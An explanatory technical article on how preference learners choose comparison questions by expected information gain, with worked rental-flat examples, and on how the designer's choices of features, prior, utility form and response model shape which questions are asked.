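# How Choosing Questions by Expected Information Gain Builds a Learner's Assumptions into Preference Elicitation

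## What a preference learner that chooses its own questions does

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them. In AI, a program called the learner usually asks the questions and uses the answers to build a model of the person's preferences. A robot, recommender or chatbot can then act on that model. Most of the questions are comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two things they like better than to rate either one with a number. For example, a robot might show someone two ways of passing a car on the motorway and ask which they would prefer as a passenger.

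Many learners also choose their own questions, which statisticians call active learning, as opposed to passive learning from whatever data arrives. A common rule is to pick the question whose answer is expected to provide the most information.

### The loop

Suppose an assistant is helping a tenant find a flat and considers only the monthly rent and the length of the commute. Its designer has allowed for three sets of preferences. A saver cares mostly about rent, a commuter cares mostly about travel time, and an even-handed tenant cares about both equally. These make up the hypothesis space, the set of preferences that the learner considers. Before the first question, the assistant gives each of them a probability of one third. These starting probabilities are the prior.

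The assistant then picks two flats and asks which one the tenant would take. The set of questions it can choose from is called the question pool. With 200 flats on the market, the pool holds 19,900 pairs. Designers often restrict the pool. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare treatment outcomes, and the pool contains only outcomes that real patients had, so that they never have to judge a medically absurd case.

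To learn anything from the answer, the assistant also needs a response model, which is an assumption about how a tenant with given preferences would answer a given question. People misread, hesitate and contradict themselves, so the response model assigns a probability to each possible answer. For example, it gives a high probability to a saver choosing the cheaper flat.

When the answer comes in, the assistant raises the probability of the hypotheses that made this answer likely and lowers the others. The new probabilities are the posterior. They take the place of the prior for the next question, and the loop starts again. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $h$, a question $Q$ and an answer $a$,

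$$P(h \mid a, Q) = \frac{P(a \mid Q, h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(a \mid Q, h')\,P(h')}$$

The top of the fraction is the hypothesis's old probability times the probability it gave to the answer. The bottom adds up this product over all hypotheses, so that the new probabilities sum to one. Because the rule multiplies, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the person answers. The same applies to any preference outside the hypothesis space.

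Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe this loop for robots in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They also assume that each answer depends only on the current question and the person's preferences. The learner can then update by multiplying in the likelihood of each new answer, without revisiting earlier ones. The assumption is convenient but fairly strong, since it rules out a tenant who gets careless by the twentieth pair or works out what they want halfway through.

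The learner can start from a prior based on demonstrations instead of a flat one. Bıyık and colleagues first have the person demonstrate the task, for instance by steering the robot arm by hand, then turn these demonstrations into a rough prior and refine it with comparisons. They also prove that, under their model of how people demonstrate, collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

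### Features, weights and the chance of an answer

The usual formal version describes each option by a short list of numbers, called its features. For the flats, let the first feature be €1,200 minus the rent, in hundreds of euros, and the second be 60 minutes minus the commute, in tens of minutes. Flat A costs €900 and is 50 minutes from work, so its features are (3, 1). Flat B costs €1,100 and is 30 minutes away, so its features are (1, 3).

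A hypothesis is then a list of weights, one per feature, and the reward of an option (how much the person is supposed to value it) is the weighted sum:

$$R(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of option $x$ and $w$ for the weights. If the saver has weights (2, 1), flat A is worth 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 to them and flat B is worth 5. In this set-up the learner infers only the weights. Bıyık and colleagues state that they take the features as given.

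The most common response model for pairs bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{A} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\text{A}) - R(\text{B}))}}$$

This is the logistic curve. When the rewards are equal, each option has a one-half chance of being chosen, and as the gap grows, the chance of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches one. $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At zero, every answer is a coin toss, and at very high values, the person nearly always picks the option with the higher reward. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that with linear rewards, the model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features.

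The designer can use $\beta$ to model more than general carelessness. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot resets $\beta$ before each question based on which features the person is expected to attend to. This is still an assumption about the person, though a more detailed one.

Two rounds of the flat example, with $\beta = 1$, show how the learner works. In the first question, the tenant chooses between flats A and B and picks A, the cheaper one. In the second, the tenant chooses between flat A and flat C, which costs €1,100 like flat B but is only 20 minutes from work. The tenant picks A again.

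| Hypothesis | Weights (rent, commute) | Prior | Chance of A over B | After the first answer | Chance of A over C | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 2, 1 | 33% | 88% | 59% | 73% | 87% |
| Even-handed | 1.5, 1.5 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Commuter | 1, 2 | 33% | 12% | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |

After two answers, the assistant has almost ruled out the commuter. If the tenant had chosen flat C in the second round, the probabilities would have been 31% for the saver, 54% for the even-handed tenant and 15% for the commuter, so a single answer can still undo much of the effect of earlier ones.

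*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) uses the same linear reward and Bradley-Terry curve as the flat and robot examples, but for comparisons between two replies written by a language model.

### Why the learner does not draw its questions at random

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can provide at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. Identifying one of three equally likely hypotheses takes about 1.6 bits, so it requires at least two answers. Realistic hypothesis spaces are much larger. Five features with ten possible weights each make 100,000 combinations, or 16.6 bits, so even a person who never made a mistake would have to answer 17 questions before the learner could be sure of the right combination. Real answers are noisy, which raises that number.

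Most questions also provide far less than one bit of information. Suppose the assistant offers a flat at €1,000 and 40 minutes against one at €1,100 and 50 minutes. The first is cheaper and nearer, so the tenant has the same 95% chance of choosing it under all three hypotheses. The answer therefore doesn't change the probabilities, and the tenant's effort is wasted. A learner that draws pairs at random from the pool will ask many questions like this.

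The effort matters because people tire and their time is valuable. Bıyık and colleagues give every question a penalty, which may reflect the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. They subtract this penalty from the question's value and end the session once no remaining question is worth more than its penalty. The designer has to supply the penalty function, so the stopping point depends on how well the designer guesses the person's patience.

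According to the Stanford slides, choosing questions carefully can reduce the effort of collecting comparisons by up to 80%. The slides give no source for this figure, and the saving surely depends on how uninformative the random questions would have been. In their driving simulator example, the car drives erratically with no questions, follows its lane after 30 and avoids collisions after 70. At that scale, halving the number of questions makes a real difference to the person answering them.

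The learner scores the questions in its pool and asks the one that scores highest. The usual score is expected information gain, which is how much the learner predicts the answer will reduce its uncertainty, on average. Ideally it would plan the whole interview in advance, with a branch for every possible answer. Bıyık and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, so in practice the computation becomes impractical as the interview gets longer. Their robot therefore plans only the next question, asks it, updates on the answer and repeats.

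### Where the idea came from

The score predates machine learning as a field. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician D. V. Lindley used Claude Shannon's measure of information to define how much an experiment teaches someone who starts from a given prior. He had in mind experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision. Preference learners use the same measure, although they mostly exist to support decisions. A tenant, for example, wants a good flat and doesn't care how precisely the assistant has estimated their weights.

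MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992) applied the approach to learning machines that select their own data. It derived three criteria, which differ in what the learner is supposed to gain information about. Paninski later surveyed the field and found that others had developed related ideas in statistics, computer vision and machine learning.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) extended the approach to preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. They treated a pair of options as a single input and the person's choice as a yes-or-no label, so that a classification method would also work for comparisons. They also rearranged the score into a form that is much easier to compute when the hypothesis space is very large or infinite. Their response model adds bell-curve noise to the value of each option, which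 gives a curve with nearly the same shape as Bradley-Terry's. They sided with Lindley on the question of purpose, partly for the practical reason that the designer may not know in advance what the learned model will have to do, or may want to use it for several things.

Robotics researchers took up active comparisons in the following years, at first choosing questions by a different score called volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues showed that this score wrongly ranks a question with two identical options among the best possible, and they replaced it with information gain. Their rule has since spread. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to rewards computed by a neural network rather than from a short list of weights.

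Language models are the latest setting. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds a step in which the system chooses the pairs to compare. It favours either pairs of strong replies or pairs for which it is least confident about which reply will be preferred. The second criterion is closely related to information gain but not identical to it. In other systems, the language model asks the user questions that it generates during the conversation.

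MacKay warned in 1992 that all the criteria he proposed assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and wrote that this "may prove to be their main weakness". In the flats example, the assistant calculates the value of each question from its three hypotheses, their current probabilities and its response model. Suppose the tenant mostly wants a quiet street. None of the three hypotheses describes such a person, but their probabilities will still add up to one after each answer, and may well concentrate on one of them.

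Anyone who builds or audits such a system therefore needs to know whether choosing questions this way unavoidably directs the person, by shaping what they think about, or the result, by determining which evidence the learner receives. They also need to know what the learner concludes when the person's true preferences are not among its hypotheses.

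## How the learner scores a question

To calculate a question's expected information gain (EIG), the learner first needs a way to put a number on its uncertainty.

### Measuring uncertainty

The measure of uncertainty is Shannon's entropy. For a set of hypotheses with probabilities $P(h)$, it is

$$H = \sum_h P(h)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(h)}$$

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 2 bits for four. If two hypotheses have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.469 bits, so a learner that is 90% sure still has nearly half the uncertainty it had when the two were equally likely.

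In the earlier example with the saver, the even-handed tenant and the commuter, entropy starts at 1.58 bits. It falls to 1.27 after the first answer and to 0.57 after the second. If the tenant had chosen flat C in the second round, entropy would have risen to 1.42 bits, so a single answer can leave the learner less certain than it was. But the average entropy after the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each answer is, can never be higher than the current entropy. For the second question, that average is 1.00 bits, so its EIG is 1.27 − 1.00 = 0.27 bits.

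### Two ways to write the same score

That calculation follows the definition directly. The learner imagines each possible answer in turn, updates its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and measures the entropy that would remain:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(h) - \sum_a P(a \mid Q)\,H(h \mid a, Q)$$

The weights $P(a \mid Q)$ are the learner's forecast of the answer, made before it asks the person the question. It calculates them by averaging the predictions of its hypotheses, $P(a \mid Q) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(a \mid Q, h)$. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, describes this step as simulating outcomes from the model.

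This version is expensive. With 19,900 pairs of flats and two possible answers to each, the assistant would have to carry out 39,800 trial updates before every question. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by measuring entropy over the answers instead of over the hypotheses:

$$\text{EIG}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \sum_h P(h)\,H(a \mid Q, h)$$

The two formulas always give the same number, because both are rearrangements of

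$$\sum_h \sum_a P(h)\,P(a \mid Q, h)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid Q, h)}{P(a \mid Q)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside the logarithm equals $P(h \mid a, Q)/P(h)$, the factor by which the answer would change the hypothesis's probability. Depending on how the logarithm is split, the result is written with entropies over hypotheses or over answers. The quantity is called the mutual information between answer and hypothesis, and it is symmetric, so the answer provides as much information about the hypothesis as the hypothesis would about the answer.

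The version over answers is also easier to interpret. $H(a \mid Q)$ is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The sum subtracted from it is small when each hypothesis gives one answer a high probability. A question therefore scores high when the learner can't predict the answer but could if it knew which hypothesis was true, which only happens if the hypotheses predict different answers. Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) for this reason.

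Both parts of the score are necessary. Suppose a robot is learning how fast it should move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that a robot that only tries to split its hypotheses in half would offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Subtracting the average entropy given each hypothesis rules out such questions, because every hypothesis predicts something close to a coin toss. In their user study, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, the older score.

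The subtracted part, which Bıyık and colleagues call the human's uncertainty, is the uncertainty that the response model attributes to the human. If the model is wrong about what people find easy to compare, the score will be wrong in the same way.

### Three questions and two learners

The scores are easy to check by hand in a simpler version of the flat search, where flats differ in price, commute and whether they have a garden. Each hypothesis describes a tenant who cares about only one of these features. Under the response model, the tenant has a 0.9 probability of picking the flat that is better on that feature, and picks at random if the two flats are equal on it.

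The question pool contains three questions. The last three columns give the chance that each kind of tenant chooses the first flat.

| Question | First flat | Second flat | Price only | Commute only | Garden only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cheap, far, no garden | dear, near, no garden | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | cheap, no garden | dear, garden, same commute | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | garden | no garden, otherwise identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

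Two designers build assistants for this market, Learner A and Learner B. Learner A's hypotheses are "price only" and "commute only", and Learner B's are "price only" and "garden only". Each learner assigns equal probability to its two hypotheses.

For Learner A on question 1, "price only" gives the cheap flat a 0.9 chance of being chosen and "commute only" gives it 0.1, so the learner's forecast is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, one answer has a 0.9 chance, so the entropy is 0.469 bits. The score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Calculating the score from uncertainty about the hypotheses gives the same result, because the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and either answer would move the hypotheses to 90% and 10%, leaving 0.469 bits.

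For Learner B, the same question is much less useful. "Price only" gives the cheap flat a chance of 0.9, but "garden only" gives it 0.5, because neither flat has a garden. The learner therefore forecasts a 0.7 chance that the tenant will choose the cheap flat, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The average entropy given each hypothesis is (0.469 + 1)/2 = 0.734 bits, so the score is 0.147 bits. Most of the score comes from the less likely answer, the expensive flat, which would lower the probability of "price only" from 50% to 17%. Choosing the cheap flat would raise it only to 64%.

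| Learner | Question | Forecast for first flat | Entropy of the forecast | Average entropy given each hypothesis | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | **0.531** |
| A | 2 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | **0.531** |
| B | 3 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

Learner A first asks the tenant to trade price against commute, and Learner B first asks them to trade price against a garden. The tenant is the same person in both cases and hasn't said anything yet, so the difference comes entirely from the second hypothesis on each designer's list.

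If learner A scored questions only by how uncertain its forecast was, questions 1 and 3 would tie at 1 bit, although question 3 can't teach it anything. Houlsby and colleagues describe an older method, maximum entropy sampling, that leaves out the subtracted part like this. It works for some regression problems, where the noise is the same for every question, but in classification it tends to keep asking about cases where the answer is close to random.

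### Computing the score from samples

With two hypotheses, the learner can calculate the score exactly. With five continuous weights or a neural network it can't, so it uses a sample. It draws $M$ hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_M$ from the current posterior, so that probable hypotheses appear more often, and computes

$$\text{EIG}(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(a \mid Q, h_m)\,\log_2\frac{P(a \mid Q, h_m)}{\bar P(a \mid Q)}$$

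where $\bar P(a \mid Q)$ is the average of $P(a \mid Q, h_m)$ over the sample. This is the estimator that Bıyık and colleagues use in their robots. If the sample consists of one "price only" and one "commute only" hypothesis, the average for question 1 is 0.5. Each hypothesis contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531, so the estimate is again 0.531 bits. One sample serves for every question in the pool, and the learner needs no trial updates.

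Some systems attach weights to the samples instead of drawing them in proportion to their probability. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) does this while asking an expert how pairs of variables are causally related. Each question has three possible answers, so the sum over $a$ has three terms. *QUIVER* (2026), which helps a decision-maker weigh competing objectives, estimates the version over hypotheses instead. It simulates an answer, updates the weights, records the fall in entropy and averages over many repetitions. Its questions sometimes ask for a number rather than a choice, so it can't always sum over every possible answer.

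Questions with open-ended answers are generally harder to score because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, the learner has to estimate the forecast separately for each simulated answer, using a second round of sampling inside the first. Basic estimators of this kind are slow, and biased whenever the inner sample is finite. Comparisons avoid the problem because they have only two answers, which is another reason to use them in preference learning.

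When a neural network computes the reward, the learner needs a substitute for samples from a posterior. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tried two in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. One trains several networks from different random starting points, and the other randomly switches off parts of a single network each time it makes a prediction. The learner treats each network, or each partly disabled copy, as one hypothesis.

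Shin and colleagues also compared information gain with a simpler score. Each sampled hypothesis votes for one option, and the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the first option. This score ignores how confident each vote is. Two hypotheses that give the first option chances of 51% and 49% split the vote just as two at 90% and 10% do, but the information gain is 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.531 bits in the second. In the experiments, the simpler score did best when the votes came from separately trained networks. I would not take this as evidence against information gain itself, because both scores used rough approximations of a posterior.

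When the learner samples hypotheses, any hypothesis left out of the sample has no influence on the next question, even if its probability is above zero. With 100 samples, a hypothesis with a probability of 1% is left out 37% of the time.

### What can and cannot change a score

Learner A gives question 3 a score of exactly zero because both of its hypotheses predict a coin toss. A question scores zero whenever every hypothesis with non-zero probability predicts the same chances for the answer, whatever those chances are. The forecast then has those chances too, so the two entropies are equal and cancel out. The earlier question in which one flat was both cheaper and nearer also scores zero, although all three hypotheses gave the same answer a high probability. So does a question with two identical options, which Bıyık and colleagues show to be the worst possible question under this score.

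Conversely, the score is above zero whenever two hypotheses with non-zero probability predict different chances, because the entropy of a mixture is then higher than the average entropy of its parts. EIG therefore measures only how far the learner's hypotheses differ in their predictions. Even if the tenant wants a garden above all else, this cannot raise question 3's score for Learner A.

A hypothesis with a prior of zero never influences which question the learner chooses. The learner weights each hypothesis's contribution to the forecast and to the average entropy by its probability, so both contributions are zero. Bayes' rule keeps the probability at zero after every answer, so they stay zero in later rounds. Even describing "garden only" to Learner A in full detail would leave all three scores unchanged if its prior remained zero. With a prior of 1%, question 3's score would rise from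 zero to 0.005 bits, but question 1 would still rank first at 0.526 bits.

A question's score depends on the person only through their answers so far and anything the designer already knew about them and built into the prior. According to Rainforth and colleagues, for a given model, the history of questions and answers contains everything relevant to the next choice. Two tenants who have given the same answers to the same questions will get the same next question, however different they are, if the learner breaks ties and draws samples in the same way.

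The system in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) personalises vibration feedback. How much a user's next answer is worth depends partly on how confident they will be in it. That confidence isn't known when the system chooses the question, so the system assumes a fixed noise level. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), the learner represents a person's taste as a point in space and constructs the best question directly instead of searching a pool of questions. If its posterior is a bell curve, it centres the question on its current average estimate of that point.

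If the next question depends only on the model and the history, the designer can work out the rule for choosing it before questioning anyone. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) does this by training a neural network on simulated respondents, whose preferences come from the prior and whose answers come from the response model. The trained network takes in the history and returns the next question within milliseconds. One of the paper's motivating cases is a survey of political opinions, in which the same network, trained before the survey begins, could question many participants. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

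The network can also plan ahead, unlike the usual rule. Foster and colleagues give the example of making two cuts in a line so that the pieces are as even as possible. A rule that looks one step ahead makes the first cut in the middle and the second at a quarter or three quarters of the length, whereas planning both cuts together gives thirds. Bıyık and colleagues prove that choosing one question at a time still comes close to the best possible sequence if the learner may ask somewhat more questions. However, both the planning and the guarantee define success as information gained according to the model. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) states that choosing by EIG is optimal one step ahead "if the predictive model is correct".

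### When the answers make no difference

In the flat search, the tenant's answers change the scores. Learner A's score for question 2 falls from 0.147 to 0.062 bits if the tenant picks the cheap flat in question 1, and to 0.048 bits if they pick the near one. Question 1 still has the highest score after either answer, at 0.211 bits, but in a larger pool of questions such shifts can change which question comes next.

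Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, examine a case in which even this influence disappears. In Bayesian linear regression, the answer is a number, equal to a weighted sum of features plus bell-curve noise of a fixed size $\sigma$. The learner's beliefs about the weights are also a bell curve, with a mean $M$ and a covariance matrix $S$, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors are related. After a question with features $\phi$, the covariance becomes

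$$S_{\text{new}} = \left(S^{-1} + \frac{\phi\phi^T}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

and the score of a question is

$$\text{EIG} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\phi^T S\,\phi}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Neither formula includes the answer. The answer changes the mean, the learner's best guess of the weights, but the score doesn't depend on the mean. The learner can therefore calculate every future question before it asks the first one.

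For example, suppose the tenant rates one flat at a time with a number. The pool contains the three flats from the first example, with features (3, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (1, 4) for C. The weights are independent, each with a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. Flat C has the highest score at the start, 2.08 bits against 1.73 for each of the others. (Scores can exceed one bit here because a rating has more than two possible values.) After the assistant asks about C, the highest score is A's in the second round, at 1.52 bits, then C's in the third, at 0.47, and A's in the fourth, at 0.45. The assistant asks about C, A, C and A in these four rounds, and not about B, whether the tenant loves flat C or hates it.

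Relatedly, Rainforth and colleagues note that when the learner fits a straight line, the most informative question is always at one end of the range, whatever the prior. This is because two points far apart fix a line better than two close together. If the true relationship bends in the middle, the learner will never ask a question there.

Sloman and colleagues point out that in linear regression, the mix of questions depends only on the model and the prior, so it is the same whether the model is right, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Even if the answers showed that the person doesn't fit the model at all, the learner would keep asking the questions it chose at the start. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model are not linear in this sense, so the answers do affect which questions come next, but only by shifting probability among the hypotheses the learner already has.

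## Which of the designer's choices decide what gets asked

Before the first question, the designer of a preference learner has to choose the features, the form of the utility, the response model, the prior, the question pool, what to gain information about, and when to stop. Each choice can change which questions the learner asks, even for the same person.

### The features

According to *Asking Smarter Questions*, a designer can write features by hand, have the robot learn them, or extract them from a language model's knowledge of the task. If the designer leaves a feature out, the learner will never ask about it on purpose. An assistant that records only price and commute gives the garden question a score of zero, as learner A did, and no prior or utility the designer adds later can change that.

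A feature can also be a poor measure of what the person cares about. In the kitchen scene of *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot measures how far its arm is from the centre of the cooktop. The stove is large, so the arm can pass close to the stove's edge and still be well away from the centre.

A feature's units also affect which questions get asked. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the tenant likes or dislikes high floors, and considers weights of +1 and −1 equally likely. It could ask about two flats that are two floors apart. If the feature counts floors, the flats differ by 2 and the question is expected to yield 0.47 bits. If the feature gives the height in tens of metres, they differ by about 0.6 and the same question is expected to yield 0.06 bits. Bıyık and colleagues rescale their features so that each varies equally across random robot movements, which keeps arbitrary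 units from affecting what the robot asks.

The argument for a short list is the number of questions, since each extra feature with ten possible weights adds 3.3 bits of uncertainty.

### The form of the utility

In an additive utility, each feature contributes its own amount regardless of the others. Suppose one kind of tenant always wants a parking space and another wants one only if the flat is far from work. An additive learner can't represent the second tenant. It predicts the same answer to "parking or no parking?" for nearby and distant flats, so it gives both questions the same score. Now take a learner that allows interactions and considers the two kinds of tenant equally likely. With the 90% reliability used earlier, it expects to gain 0.15 bits from asking about nearby flats and nothing from asking about distant ones, where both tenants would take the parking space.

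A learner that models preferences as rules asks more about thresholds than one that assumes an additive utility. Under an additive utility, only the difference in rent counts, so asking the tenant to choose between €900 and €1,100 is as informative as asking them to choose between €1,100 and €1,300, if the commutes are the same in both questions. Now suppose the learner thinks the tenant has a firm rent limit of either €1,000 or €1,200. The tenant takes the nearer flat if both are within the limit, takes the cheaper one if only that one is, and picks at random if neither is. If the more expensive flat is the nearer one in both questions, the expected information gain is 0.53 bits for the first question and only 0.15 bits for the second.

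A Gaussian process treats the reward of every option as unknown, without giving the features weights, and assumes that similar options have similar rewards. The designer chooses how quickly this similarity in reward fades as options become less alike. An answer reduces uncertainty mostly around the options in the question, so the learner tends to ask next about parts of the market it hasn't covered yet. Bıyık and colleagues suggest this approach for cases where a weighted sum of features is too simple. They use the weighted sum themselves because data from people controlling physical robots is expensive, and a simple reward needs less of it.

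Neural networks can represent more complicated rewards, but the learner then has to simplify how it represents its uncertainty. The system in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* keeps a probability distribution over only 200 numbers, which determine all the network's settings. Reward functions that no combination of these numbers can produce have probability zero, so they don't affect which questions the system asks. The paper warns that this compression could neglect minority preferences. Its simulations compared five methods for representing uncertainty about a network, including this one, and three scores for choosing questions. Information gain was the only score with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. The simulated answers followed the Bradley-Terry model, which the learners also assumed, so the result doesn't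 show how the scores compare when people's answers don't follow that model.

### The response model and its noise

Volume removal, the older score in robotics, shows what happens when a learner ignores how hard a question is to answer. Before the learner rescales its updated probabilities to add up to one, their sum is the forecast $P(a \mid Q)$, so the answer has removed $1 - P(a \mid Q)$ of the probability. The average removal is

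$$1 - \sum_a P(a \mid Q)^2$$

With two possible answers, this is highest when the forecast is fifty-fifty, whatever the reason, so two identical options get the top score. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at other, more useful questions.

Their user study compared the two scores. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot reaching for a target. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen using each score, in random order and without knowing which score was used for which question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

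Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, and this difference was significant in the two simulations. At the end of the simulated tasks, they preferred the behaviour learned with information gain. The study supports using this score with this response model. However, participants ranked the features before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers, which may have brought their answers closer to the model.

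The response model determines which questions count as easy. Under Bradley-Terry, choosing a flat that gains 10 points on rent and loses 8 on commute is just as easy as choosing one that gains 2 points on rent alone, although most people would find the second choice simpler. For designers who want simpler questions, Bıyık and colleagues propose a penalty that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest.

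Allowing the answer "about equal" helps too. The response model then needs a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference people notice. At the paper's setting of $\delta = 1$, the model predicts this answer 46% of the time for two identical options. In simulations, the extra answer reduced mistakes whether questions were chosen by information gain or by volume removal, and learning was still faster with information gain.

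The assumed noise also affects which trade-offs the learner asks about. Suppose the tenant values each ten minutes off the commute at €40, €80, €120 or €160 a month, with equal probability, and €100 of rent counts as one unit of reward. The pool contains two questions. In the first, one flat is €100 cheaper but ten minutes further from work, so the hypotheses split evenly between the two flats. In the second, one flat is €200 cheaper but 40 minutes further away, and only a tenant with the lowest value would prefer it.

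| Assumed reliability | €100 cheaper, 10 minutes further | €200 cheaper, 40 minutes further |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.03 bits | **0.23 bits** |
| $\beta = 20$ | **0.93 bits** | 0.81 bits |

The assistant asks about the larger differences if the designer assumes that the tenant makes many mistakes, and about the finer trade-off if the designer assumes that the tenant almost never makes one. Assuming more noise in the answers also protects the learner against errors in its model.

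### The prior

A designer can start the learner with a flat prior or one built from demonstrations. To measure how much demonstrations help, Bıyık and colleagues simulated a driving task, a lunar landing and a reaching task, choosing questions by volume removal. After one demonstration and ten questions, the learner estimated the weights about as accurately as after 20 to 35 questions alone. Three demonstrations were worse than one in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are difficult to give. The poor ones concentrated the prior more on the wrong weights, and the answers to the questions then had to correct it.

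Merker, Walker and Bobu try to prevent this in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to a person nearby. The demonstrations then contain good information about the laptop and misleading information about the person. The robot sorts the features into three groups and gives each group a different prior. Statistical patterns in the demonstrations show which features the teacher taught well and which they neglected. To judge whether each feature is relevant, the robot asks a language model ten times and uses the majority answer.

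| Feature | Centre of the prior for its weight | Width of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | estimate from the demonstrations | as narrow as the demonstrations justify |
| Neglected | zero | flat, so no value is favoured |
| Irrelevant | zero | narrow |

The prior is a joint bell curve over all the weights. For an irrelevant feature's weight, the prior's precision (one divided by the variance) is the median precision of the well-taught weights times the share of votes for "irrelevant".

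This prior changes which questions the assistant asks, even though the scoring rule stays the same. Suppose the tenant answers with a number for how much better the first flat is, so that the formula for linear regression applies. The noise has variance 1, and each question compares two flats that differ by one unit in a single feature. If the prior variance of every weight is 1, each question is expected to yield 0.5 bits. Now suppose the tenant has taught the assistant about price but not the commute, and the language model has classified gardens as irrelevant. If the variances are 0.1 for price and garden and 4 for commute, the commute question is expected to yield 1.16 bits and the other two 0.07 each, so the assistant asks about the commute.

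Merker and colleagues tested the prior in two simulated scenes, in which a robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. They varied which one or two features the demonstrations neglected, which gave 20 set-ups, and measured the true reward of the robot's highest-ranked movements. The new prior beat the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one stove set-up.

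Better questions account for only part of this gain. Merker and colleagues think much of it comes from the new prior, which removes misleading information about neglected features before the robot asks anything. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it lost good information the same way. Its performance then started lower and recovered only after the answers had replaced that information.

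They also ran a user study with 12 people, using the coffee scene. Each participant tried the standard prior and the new one, both with and without an on-screen explanation. For each of these four combinations, they completed two tasks and answered ten questions per task. The new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for each) and by similar amounts, and they worked best together. However, the starting data came from simulated demonstrations, the robot was given the correct grouping of the features, and the experimenters told participants which four objectives to pursue. The study therefore shows how well people can convey assigned preferences to a robot that already has correct information about what it has yet to learn.

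The explanation told participants which feature the robot was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked them to focus on it when comparing the two movements. The method's response model then sets $\beta$ to zero for all other features, which amounts to assuming that participants ignored them. Suppose the flat assistant asks a tenant to focus on the garden, and the tenant picks the flat without one because it is €300 cheaper. The assistant will conclude that the tenant cares less about gardens.

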